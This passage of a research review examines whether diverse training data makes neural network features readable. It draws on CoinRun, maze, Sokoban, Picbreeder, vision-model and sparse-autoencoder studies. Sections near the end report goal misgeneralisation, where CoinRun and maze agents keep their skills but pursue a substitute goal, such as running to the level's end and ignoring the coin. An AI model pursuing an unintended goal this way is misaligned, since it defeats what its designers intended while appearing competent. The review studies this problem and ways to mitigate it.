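| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent fail because of buzzsaws about 34 times as often and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. Editing a feature gives much better evidence than the ratings because it tests a specific prediction about what the feature does.

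The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The agent failed 32.20% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, and the edit produced only about 40% of the extra failures that invisibility did. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the eight features didn't reveal.

The researchers edited only the agent trained on unlimited levels. A similar edit to an agent trained on 100 levels could have tested whether its features were meaningless or just unfamiliar to the raters.

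### More varied pictures did not help

If the early layers are hard to read because of a lack of visual variety, adding variety should help. Hilton and colleagues tested this using *feature visualisation*, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase a neuron's activation. The method produces recognisable patterns for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the CoinRun agent, it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer.

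They retrained the agent with procedurally generated artwork, added two kinds of noise to the images, and briefly tried training on images designed to fool the network. None of this noticeably improved the visualisations.

Their explanation is that CoinRun takes very little visual skill. Even with varied artwork, an agent can succeed by detecting small configurations of pixels. Evidence from another game fits this explanation. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a maze agent seemed to prefer one shape over another because of the colour channel it happened to use to detect its goal.

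The failed attempts led the researchers to suggest two refinements to the hypothesis. First, diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires, because variety that a network can ignore doesn't shape its features. Second, a lack of diversity at a low level seemed to make features harder to interpret at every level. This second effect may reflect a limitation of feature visualisation, which has to work backwards through the early layers to reach a later one. The third layer's features were readable when the researchers looked at real screens that activated them, so a failed visualisation doesn't prove that a feature is unreadable.

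### Later evidence from generated games

No one appears to have published a direct replication, which would vary the number of levels and measure how readable the features become. Later studies either vary the number of levels but measure something else, or examine features without varying the number of levels.

Much of this work uses Procgen, a set of 16 games with level generators, including a slightly different version of CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the set, found that agents can need as many as 10,000 levels before they do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The CoinRun ratings also became high at roughly 10,000 levels.

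Training on more levels doesn't always reduce memorisation. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents on between 1 and 200 levels of each Procgen game and measured the *stiffness* of their value functions, meaning how far an update for one screen also improves the estimates for others. Stiffness fell in most of the games as the number of levels rose, which the paper interprets as a sign of more memorisation. It could also fall because screens from different levels have less in common. The result doesn't conflict with the CoinRun study, in which readability improved clearly only above 1,000 levels.

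*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared the attention and internal representations of five agents trained on procedurally generated environments. The agents differed in their learning methods, so the comparison is about algorithms, not the diversity of the training data.

The closest match to the CoinRun features comes from a maze game. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. They found that 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced these channels' activations with activations from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese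 was in the same place in both mazes.

They could often redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. But moving the real cheese worked better than any of their edits, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found. The CoinRun agent similarly had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The maze study complicates the hypothesis because the channels tracked the cheese across the whole maze, even though the cheese was always within a 5 by 5 region in the top right corner during training. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so a detector learned in one corner also works in the others. The architecture can therefore produce some of the generality that the hypothesis attributes to diverse data. Mini and colleagues also examined more than a dozen agents trained with other cheese regions. This is close to an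 experiment on diversity, but they compared the agents' behaviour, not the readability of their features.

Two studies of CoinRun itself were less encouraging. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that ran past coins in unfamiliar places, and trained a second network to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. Given the raw screen, this network asked for help 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. Given only the agent's second-to-last layer, it asked less often with a coin (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). They conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin.

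This doesn't contradict Hilton and colleagues' coin feature, because they found it in an early-to-middle layer of a different network. They also found the later layers hard to read. The test is also indirect, since the second network might not have used information about coins that was available to it.

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the reward for each move in CoinRun, using data from nearly 10,000 playthroughs. The predictions were accurate on new data from the same source, with an error of 0.046 compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. Filan then looked for a linear representation of the distance between the agent and the coin, which a network could use to detect when the agent had reached the coin. The best probe, again at the third of five convolutional layers, explained only about half of the variance in distance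 on screens showing both.

Filan also edited 16 screens so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it. The average predicted reward fell from 9.7 to 0.15 in one network and 0.3 in another, although the correct prediction was still 10. One of the networks predicted average rewards of 40 to 70 for images of random pixels. Filan suggests that the assumption behind these tools, that networks represent understandable features linearly, may be wrong.

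That conclusion may be too strong. As a check, Filan trained networks to output the average distance between dots of the same colour, a task that depends directly on distances. Probes still explained only about half of the variance in the individual distances, so a middling score in CoinRun may be weak evidence about whether a network represents the concept. The dot networks weren't very accurate, though, which could account for their low scores. Predicting rewards is also a different task from playing, and only about 1% of the moves earned any reward.

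The most thorough account of a game agent's features comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. A generator produces the training levels, as *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found that linear probes on the agent's activations could predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The researchers could also steer the agent towards a different plan by changing these activations.

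In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that probes were unnecessary for a similar agent because single channels represented the plan. They labelled 75 of the network's 96 channels and couldn't interpret the other 21. Of the labelled channels, 59 were path channels, which recorded the future path of a box or of the agent. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to 37 path channels chosen at random, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 channels that weren't path channels. Editing the channels for box movement made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time.

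These features describe plans, which are more abstract than the objects in CoinRun. This fits the hypothesis, because a new Sokoban layout usually requires a new plan, whereas a CoinRun agent can follow much the same strategy in every level. But the network's architecture also favours them. Its hidden layers have one cell for each square of the board, so a channel can represent a path by being active in the cells along that path.

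Neither Sokoban study varied the number of training levels, so neither can separate these explanations. However, Taufeeque and colleagues offer a better measure of readability than personal ratings. They scored each channel by how well it predicts future moves, then used these scores to label channels automatically in four more networks they had trained independently. Applying this method to networks trained on 100 levels and on 100,000 would test the "only if" direction without raters who can guess which network they are looking at.

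## The case that scale and varied data do not make networks easier to read

Sceptics doubt that performance and readability generally go together, although in CoinRun the agents that could handle unfamiliar levels also tended to have features that people could read. They point to networks that do a task perfectly with disorganised internals, and to vision models whose neurons became no easier to read as the training data grew. They also question researchers' readability scores, which can be high even for untrained networks.

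### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the belief that good internal representations develop by themselves as data and computing power grow. Its main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each one, called a *compositional pattern-producing network*, takes a pixel's coordinates x and y, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Recording one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, which shows everything that neuron does, because the network has no other inputs.

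The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then randomly changed the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections, to produce the next generation. Users had no set target and could continue from pictures that others had published.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the two networks produced effectively identical pictures.

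The two networks' hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output seems to represent the two sides as symmetric, and many neurons show fine, irregular patterns that don't resemble a skull.

Two networks can draw the same picture in different ways. Suppose the eyes are at x = −0.3 and x = 0.3. A neuron that computes 2exp(−x²) − 1 has an activation of about 0.83 at both positions, so a later neuron can draw both eyes by darkening pixels where that activation is near 0.83. Another network might use one neuron to detect x = −0.3 and a separate one to detect x = 0.3. In this second network, changing a weight moves one eye and leaves the other in place.

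Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and *entangled* if things that should be independent affect one another. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce both problems.

To test this, they changed one weight at a time and observed how the image changed. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the skull's mouth opens and another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. They chose examples that showed each network at its best, and published the full set. They found the same contrast for images of a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved network for the apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side.

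The trained network might have had a tidy representation mixed across its neurons, as linear identifiability allows. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also changed weights in random combinations, a test that doesn't depend on how a layer's representation is rotated. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, but the trained one didn't. This is good evidence that the disorder doesn't come only from looking at the wrong directions, though the test covers only rotations and linear identifiability allows any invertible matrix.

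### One picture is not diverse data

A proponent of the diversity hypothesis can accept all of these results. The network was trained on all 65,536 pixels of the skull, but on only one skull. It could memorise the picture, much as the CoinRun agents could memorise 100 levels, and the hypothesis predicts that such a network will have unreadable features. The identifiability theorems don't guarantee readable features here either, because the width of the mouth never varies in the data.

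The evolved network is a harder case for proponents because it seems to contradict the claim that readable features arise *only if* training is diverse. Its neurons are readable even though it draws the same single picture. Kumar and colleagues stress that it developed this organisation without extensive examples of skulls with different mouths or eyes.

But the evolved network's ancestors had produced a variety of other pictures, and symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull. People also chose which networks became parents at every step. If they preferred symmetry, and pictures whose parts varied in recognisable ways, they may have selected for readable networks without meaning to.

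*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) provides a partial check by rerunning Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of people making the choices. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network usually produced another skull. The network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but unlike the original Picbreeder network, it had no weights that neatly opened a mouth or an eye. Human taste may explain that difference, although the new skull was also cruder than the original.

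Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data would help. They imagine training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then trillions, and leave the experiment to future work. The network might eventually reorganise around the symmetry that all skulls share, or it might build a larger patchwork with a lower error. They worry most about areas where data will always be scarce, such as new scientific hypotheses and new kinds of art. Even if a broad corpus gives a model a unified representation of arithmetic, they expect fractured representations to remain at the edge of human knowledge, where insight would be most valuable.

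### Changing the network instead of the data

Later responses mostly consider causes other than the data. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured representations because it does not determine a unique encoder. Like the theorists' argument about scrambled autoencoders, this explains why training permits a fractured representation but not why it would favour one. Thomas reports no experiments.

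Do, Shah and colleagues (*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, 2026) used the same pictures but changed the architecture. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights, gradient descent produced partly symmetric hidden neurons. They then developed a way to prune a densely connected network by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicate others in the same layer and retraining the rest. In one case, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left neurons with clearer, more symmetric patterns.

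A network's score is the share of its weights that one can nudge while a vision-language model still recognises the object. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while the new method scored above 0 on all three with the same number of weights remaining. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture. It is an imperfect measure of readability, since a weight that hardly affects the picture would also count. But the hidden neurons did become more orderly without any change in the training data.

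In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective. (Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original skull paper.) They trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when its activations were hard to compress this way. The penalty favours repeated and symmetric patterns because they are easier to compress. A network trained with the penalty to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular neurons than one trained without it, though the two networks drew nearly identical butterflies.

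Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, where networks often show *grokking*, which means they fit the training examples early and learn to solve new ones much later. In one ordinary run, a transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. With the fastest version of the penalty, the median run generalised in about a twelfth as many steps as the median ordinary run. Faster generalisation does not measure readability, but the paper also shows regular activation patterns forming gradually in the ordinary run, so a network's internals can become more orderly through longer training on the same examples.

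These experiments are evidence against a strict reading of "only if", since architecture, objective and training time all affected how organised the networks became. They don't test the "if" part, that diverse data makes features interpretable, because none varied the data's diversity.

### Evidence of fracture in large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem as the trained skull network. In one of their examples, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly counted 9 things in all three trials when given 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 10 animals in all three when given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that GPT-3 used different procedures to add up different objects. In 2025, GPT-4o's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but repeatedly failed to do the same for an ape.

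These failures are weak evidence about internal structure. GPT-3 might have had a single adding procedure and fed it the wrong numbers when the question was about birds. GPT-4 answers such questions correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it might just cover more cases while still being fractured inside. The skull shows that this is possible, so correct answers can't refute the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the models.

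The evidence from inside networks is stronger. A transformer trained on an enormous synthetic set of legal Othello games learned to represent the state of the board, but researchers found that it used a large collection of local rules instead of a general procedure. For example, one rule updates three squares if the last move was at A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. So even a huge number of examples from one source evidently doesn't guarantee a unified representation. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic partly with rules that apply only to certain ranges of numbers.

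However, the Othello rule is easily interpretable, because a person can say exactly when it applies and what it does. A fractured network may therefore consist of readable features but have so many that it is exhausting to understand. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fracture and entanglement probably also cause polysemantic neurons, but the Othello rule shows that the individual pieces of a fractured network can still be readable.

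### More data did not help people read vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the effect of scale with human participants and found that scale alone did not make vision models easier to interpret. They had reason to expect an improvement, because models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, and larger models have more units, so they have less need to store features in superposition.

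The study compared nine models, now several years old, with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Two were trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web using CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions. The study also included the same two architectures trained on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, for comparison.

The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two further images activated it more, so guessing would score 50%. Thirty people judged each unit.

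When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% for every model. Most differences between models weren't statistically significant, and none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, the oldest. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, scores were lower and tended to fall as the models' classification accuracy rose.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images came from the extremes of each unit's activations. The researchers repeated the task for two models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply with real photographs and came close to chance with synthetic images. Participants could often recognise what activated a unit most strongly without being able to predict its ordinary behaviour.

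One possible effect of the data also does not show up in the averages. In both CLIP models, later layers were clearly more readable than early ones, while the same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker trends. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may improve later layers at the expense of early ones. A proponent of the diversity hypothesis could argue that web images mostly add variety in objects and scenes, which later layers represent. But the CLIP models were also trained with a different objective, so the larger dataset may not be the cause.

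Later automated measurements found bigger differences between models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that readability varies strongly among common vision models. Vision transformers usually scored lower than convolutional networks, and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower than larger, more accurate ones. Scale may therefore help within one family of architectures even if it doesn't help across all of them. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training data either.

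### Dataset size, spanning and the choice of unit

Identifiability theory gives no reason to expect more photographs alone to help. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, so however many photographs there are, the labels can determine at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, one of the models in the study. Captions could supply many more directions, so the CLIP models are a better test. But even if they met the spanning condition, the theorem would guarantee recovery only up to a linear map and only in the last hidden layer, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues examined individual units throughout the network.

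They acknowledge that their method assumes features line up with single units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested that assumption in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs. They clustered similar activation patterns, used the clusters to define directions, and scored each direction by how much its five most activating images resembled one another. This measure of resemblance agreed moderately well with people's choices in the nine-model study, at least for early layers. By this score, the directions were more readable than the neurons, so a study of neurons alone can miss readable features.

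This reply works better as a defense of the theorems than of the diversity hypothesis. The CoinRun researchers also searched for directions, but each one they found was almost entirely a single channel. If diverse training produced readable channels in CoinRun, one might expect it to do the same in a vision model. Proponents would have to argue that 400 million web pictures weren't diverse in the ways the task required, or that the architecture or training objective prevented readable channels from forming.

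### Untrained networks can earn high scores

Klindt and colleagues repeated their comparison on untrained versions of their networks and again found that clusters were more readable than neurons. That gap must have come from the images, the architecture or the clustering method, since these networks had not been trained.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem in language models. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix, and then trained SAEs on the activations of the original and randomised models.

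To score a feature, a language model first writes a description of it from examples. A language model then reads passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A score of 0.5 means the judgements are no better than chance, and 1 means they separate correct from incorrect markings perfectly.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored relatively low, so the scores distinguished trained from randomised versions less well in larger models. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance.

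The control helps explain the high scores. In a randomised network, the word "papers" still enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find it. One feature in an untrained model responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". Such features are easy to describe, and the descriptions predict their activity well. A feature in the trained model, by contrast, responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread increased with depth in the trained model but stayed lower in the randomised ones.

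The trained model had therefore learned more abstract features, but the standard score did not show this. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains. Their result is about average scores, which can be high whether or not training has produced anything interesting.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. One version fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and another let them move only within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

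| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one property without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An angle of 37 degrees leaves some room for learning, so the restricted directions may not have been purely random. But fully trained SAEs also did badly in a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones.

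A study of diversity that relied on these scores could easily mislead. Suppose a researcher trains one model on a broad corpus and another on weather reports, then scores each on text like its own training data. The broad model gets 0.90 and the narrow one 0.86, but randomised copies of the two models get 0.87 and 0.83 on the same texts. Training has then added 0.03 in both cases, so the difference between the models comes from the texts and doesn't support the diversity hypothesis. Equal scores would also be inconclusive, since the broad model might have more abstract features that don't raise its score.

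Changing the interpretability method can also inflate scores. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a new way to translate a model's internal quantities into words, and found that the new method gave higher interpretability scores even for random matrices. Without that baseline, a comparison with the older method would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

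The CoinRun ratings are less vulnerable to this objection. The raters approved only about 20% of features at 100 levels, so they weren't finding meaning in whatever they saw. The buzzsaw edit is even stronger evidence, because an edit can't remove an untrained agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws when it never had one. But as the last row of the table shows, an SAE with partly random directions can pass an editing test if the model it is applied to has been trained. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the network has learned something about buzzsaws, but weaker evidence that the network uses the chosen direction.

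## Whether the theorems and the experiments mean the same diversity

The identifiability theorems require a different kind of variation from the one Hilton and colleagues tested in CoinRun, where they varied the number of levels. The theorems therefore don't directly explain the CoinRun result, even though both link varied training data to better internal features.

| What varies in training | Formal condition | What the theorem guarantees | Experiment that fits |
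|---|---|---|---|
| The factors' distribution, between environments | Changes in its parameters span enough directions | Functions of the factors up to a linear map, or more under extra conditions | Artificial sources in 40 time segments (Khemakhem and colleagues) |
| The class label | Differences between class points span all latent dimensions | A last hidden layer that is linear in the factors | Artificial classes (Reizinger and colleagues) |
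| The next token | Differences between output weights span the last hidden layer | A linear match between two models with identical predictions | Four sizes of GPT-2, approximately (Roeder and colleagues) |
| The yes-or-no question | Directions perpendicular to the boundaries span all factors | An encoding of the best estimate of every factor | Networks with more and fewer tasks (Vafidis and colleagues) |
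| The agent's skill | Differences between skills span the state's dimensions | Features that are linear in the true state | A simulated ant with 3 to 500 skills (Reizinger and colleagues) |
| The agent's goal | Near-best success at every goal up to some depth | The world's rules, from behaviour alone | A random world with 20 states (Richens and colleagues) |
| The number of levels from one generator | None | Nothing | The CoinRun ratings (Hilton and colleagues) |

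The last row, and the argument for it below, are inferences from the theorems' stated assumptions, not published results.

### More levels are not more environments

CoinRun's generator draws every layout from one fixed distribution. An agent trained on 100,000 levels has more samples from that distribution than an agent trained on 100, but in the theorems' terms both have a single environment. Extra levels add variety, but so do random actions in skill learning, and those provably don't count as diverse.

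Treating each level as an environment and its number as the auxiliary variable would make more levels mean more environments, but CoinRun would still differ from the theorems' setting. The theorems' learners receive that variable or learn to predict it, whereas the CoinRun agent only receives a reward for reaching the coin. The walls, buzzsaws and coin also move across the screen together as the agent runs through a level, so they are far from independent within it, and the simpler theorems wouldn't apply.

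The theorems also assume the best possible fit to unlimited data. The agent trained on 100 levels did badly on new levels because it had memorised the training levels. An ideal learner with unlimited data from the generator wouldn't overfit in this way, so the theorems don't explain why reducing overfitting would make features more readable.

Also, the readable features were in the third convolutional layer, while the theorems for classifiers and language models cover the last hidden layer, which comes much later. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

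Even for the last hidden layer, the agent has too few outputs. Nine actions give at most eight independent differences between scores. Three of the actions do nothing, so the network doesn't need to distinguish between them to play well. That leaves six useful differences, and the value function adds one more output. The last hidden layer has 512 units, and a single screen can contain a coin and several enemies, buzzsaws and boxes, each with its own position.

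Finally, a classifier learns to match the probabilities of the labels in its data, but a reward doesn't specify any probabilities to match. Two agents that reach the coin equally often and equally fast earn the same reward, even if they choose between equally good moves with different probabilities.

The theorems therefore neither predict the CoinRun trend nor conflict with it. Hilton and colleagues' explanation, that more levels make memorisation harder, doesn't depend on recovering latent factors.

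### Coins and walls that share the credit

The two accounts do agree on one point: if two factors never vary separately, the data can't tell a network which of them matters. Hilton and colleagues give an example from CoinRun, where every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value function should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. If the network credits a% to the coin and b% to the wall, the training data require only that

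a + b = 2

The network could credit 1% to each, or 3% to the coin and −1% to the wall. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this kind of ambiguity is why attributions sometimes have an unexpected sign, such as a positive one for a buzzsaw.

A million more levels of the same kind would only repeat the equation. But adding levels where a long wall appears without a coin, and the value should not rise, gives a second equation, b = 0, so a must be 2. This is a small example of the spanning condition. The original levels vary the coin and wall only along the direction (1, 1), and the new ones add (0, 1).

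### What happens when the coin moves

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right. When tested on new levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

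In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them, hardly better than the 55.50% for a simple program that cycles through three rightward moves and hits many coins by accident. They suggest the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Koch and colleagues found that the coin made no discernible difference to the value function's output either. Across 950 images, the output was much higher at the end of a level. When they made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the agent passed through it, but the agent kept going all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that chooses actions had apparently learned to move right, while the part that estimates value had learned to assign high value to the wall. Both rules fitted the training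 levels, although neither depended on the coin.

The same team tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had interpreted, and it also ignored moved coins. When they applied the interpretability tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value. Several features responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of context. The team called this analysis of the features somewhat inconclusive, but it casts doubt on the name "coin" for the original feature. Someone who looked only at ordinary levels couldn't distinguish a feature for coins from a feature for coins near the end of a level.

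A small amount of the right variation changes the behaviour. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as this share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The coins were still always near the end, but their exact position relative to it varied.

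The extra variation doesn't have to come with rewards. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that examined unrewarded images from 50 levels with moved coins and proposed two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side. A person could then choose between them with a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is better evidence that the ambiguity can be resolved than of how to resolve it.

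### How much separation is enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels, those where the intended goal and a substitute goal require different behaviour, might not be enough. Suppose a share α of training levels are informative, total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and training counts as successful if the agent's average reward is within ε of the maximum. They prove that if α is no greater than ε, an agent can pursue the substitute goal everywhere and still count as successful. It loses at most 1 on each informative level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. For example, this can happen if 1% of levels are informative and training tolerates a loss of 2%.

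The theorem establishes only that such an agent could exist, so the researchers also trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of informative levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the substitute goal is to reach the corner. Under ordinary training, agents in this game and one other pursued the substitute goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Ordinary training generated fresh levels throughout, so sample coverage was practically unlimited in every case.

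They also tested a method that gives rare levels more weight. An adversary favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of those levels. In the corner game, this lowered the required share of these levels from about 10% to 1% or less. The strongest version, which was given the best possible score for each level, was robust at every nonzero share they tested. The method fails if the generator never produces informative levels and the adversary can't create them.

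Factors that are only partly separated are *correlated*. Suppose we estimate the separate effects of two factors by ordinary linear regression. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimate is proportional to 1/(n(1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of examples. To reach the same precision as with independent factors, we need about 5 times as many examples at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 times as many at 0.99. Sample coverage can therefore make up for weak separation, but if the factors are not separated at all (ρ = 1), no number of examples is enough.

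Nielsen and colleagues cite Träuble and colleagues (2021), who found that disentanglement methods that assume independent factors are not robust when the true factors are correlated.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derive a similar trade-off for environments. Their inputs have two parts. The invariant part predicts the label in the same way in every environment, while the relationship between the spurious part and the label can change. In the simplest case, each spurious feature equals μY plus noise, where Y is the label and μ depends on the environment. The diversity γ is the largest difference in μ between two environments for any one feature. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

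k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of invariant ones, and E is the number of environments.

Suppose there is one spurious feature and two environments. If μ is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, γ is 1. If μ is 1 and 0.9, γ is 0.1, and the learner needs 100 times as many samples. If μ is the same in both, the invariant part cannot be identified from any number of samples. So a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

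The formula also assumes that the environments differ in enough directions. A large γ might come from a single spurious feature while the others never change. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the differences between environments to span every spurious direction. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, though they note that fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. Their requirement is the spanning condition again, and γ measures by how wide a margin the data satisfy it.

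The simulations varied diversity and sample size separately. Raising diversity (γ) from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The first gain is larger partly because it starts from a lower baseline, so the figures don't establish that diversity matters more in general. They do show that too little of either can limit how many invariant features are correctly selected.

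A network could fail to separate two factors even when the data determine them, because finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues prove, assuming that a related search problem is hard, that exhaustive search can solve some cases that no reasonably fast algorithm can solve with a similar number of samples. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

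*Beyond identifiability* proves that finite samples are enough to recover latent causal factors in linear models. The number of interventions required grows only logarithmically, and their targets don't have to be designed in advance. This makes the theorists' requirements seem less demanding, but a larger sample from one environment still can't replace the interventions.

### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

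The theorems for classifiers and language models assume that two networks make exactly the same predictions, which real networks never do. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly equivalent representations. They measure the difference between predictions by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the amount by which one network's cross-entropy exceeds the minimum when the other network supplies the labels.

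Suppose two game agents choose between running, jumping and waiting. On one screen, the first agent gives these actions probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, and the second gives them 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001. The KL divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.0017. But the identifiability proof uses log-ratios of probabilities, and the log-ratio of jumping to waiting is 0 for the first agent and 2.94 for the second. Differences in the probabilities of rare actions hardly affect the divergence but can greatly affect the geometry of the representations.

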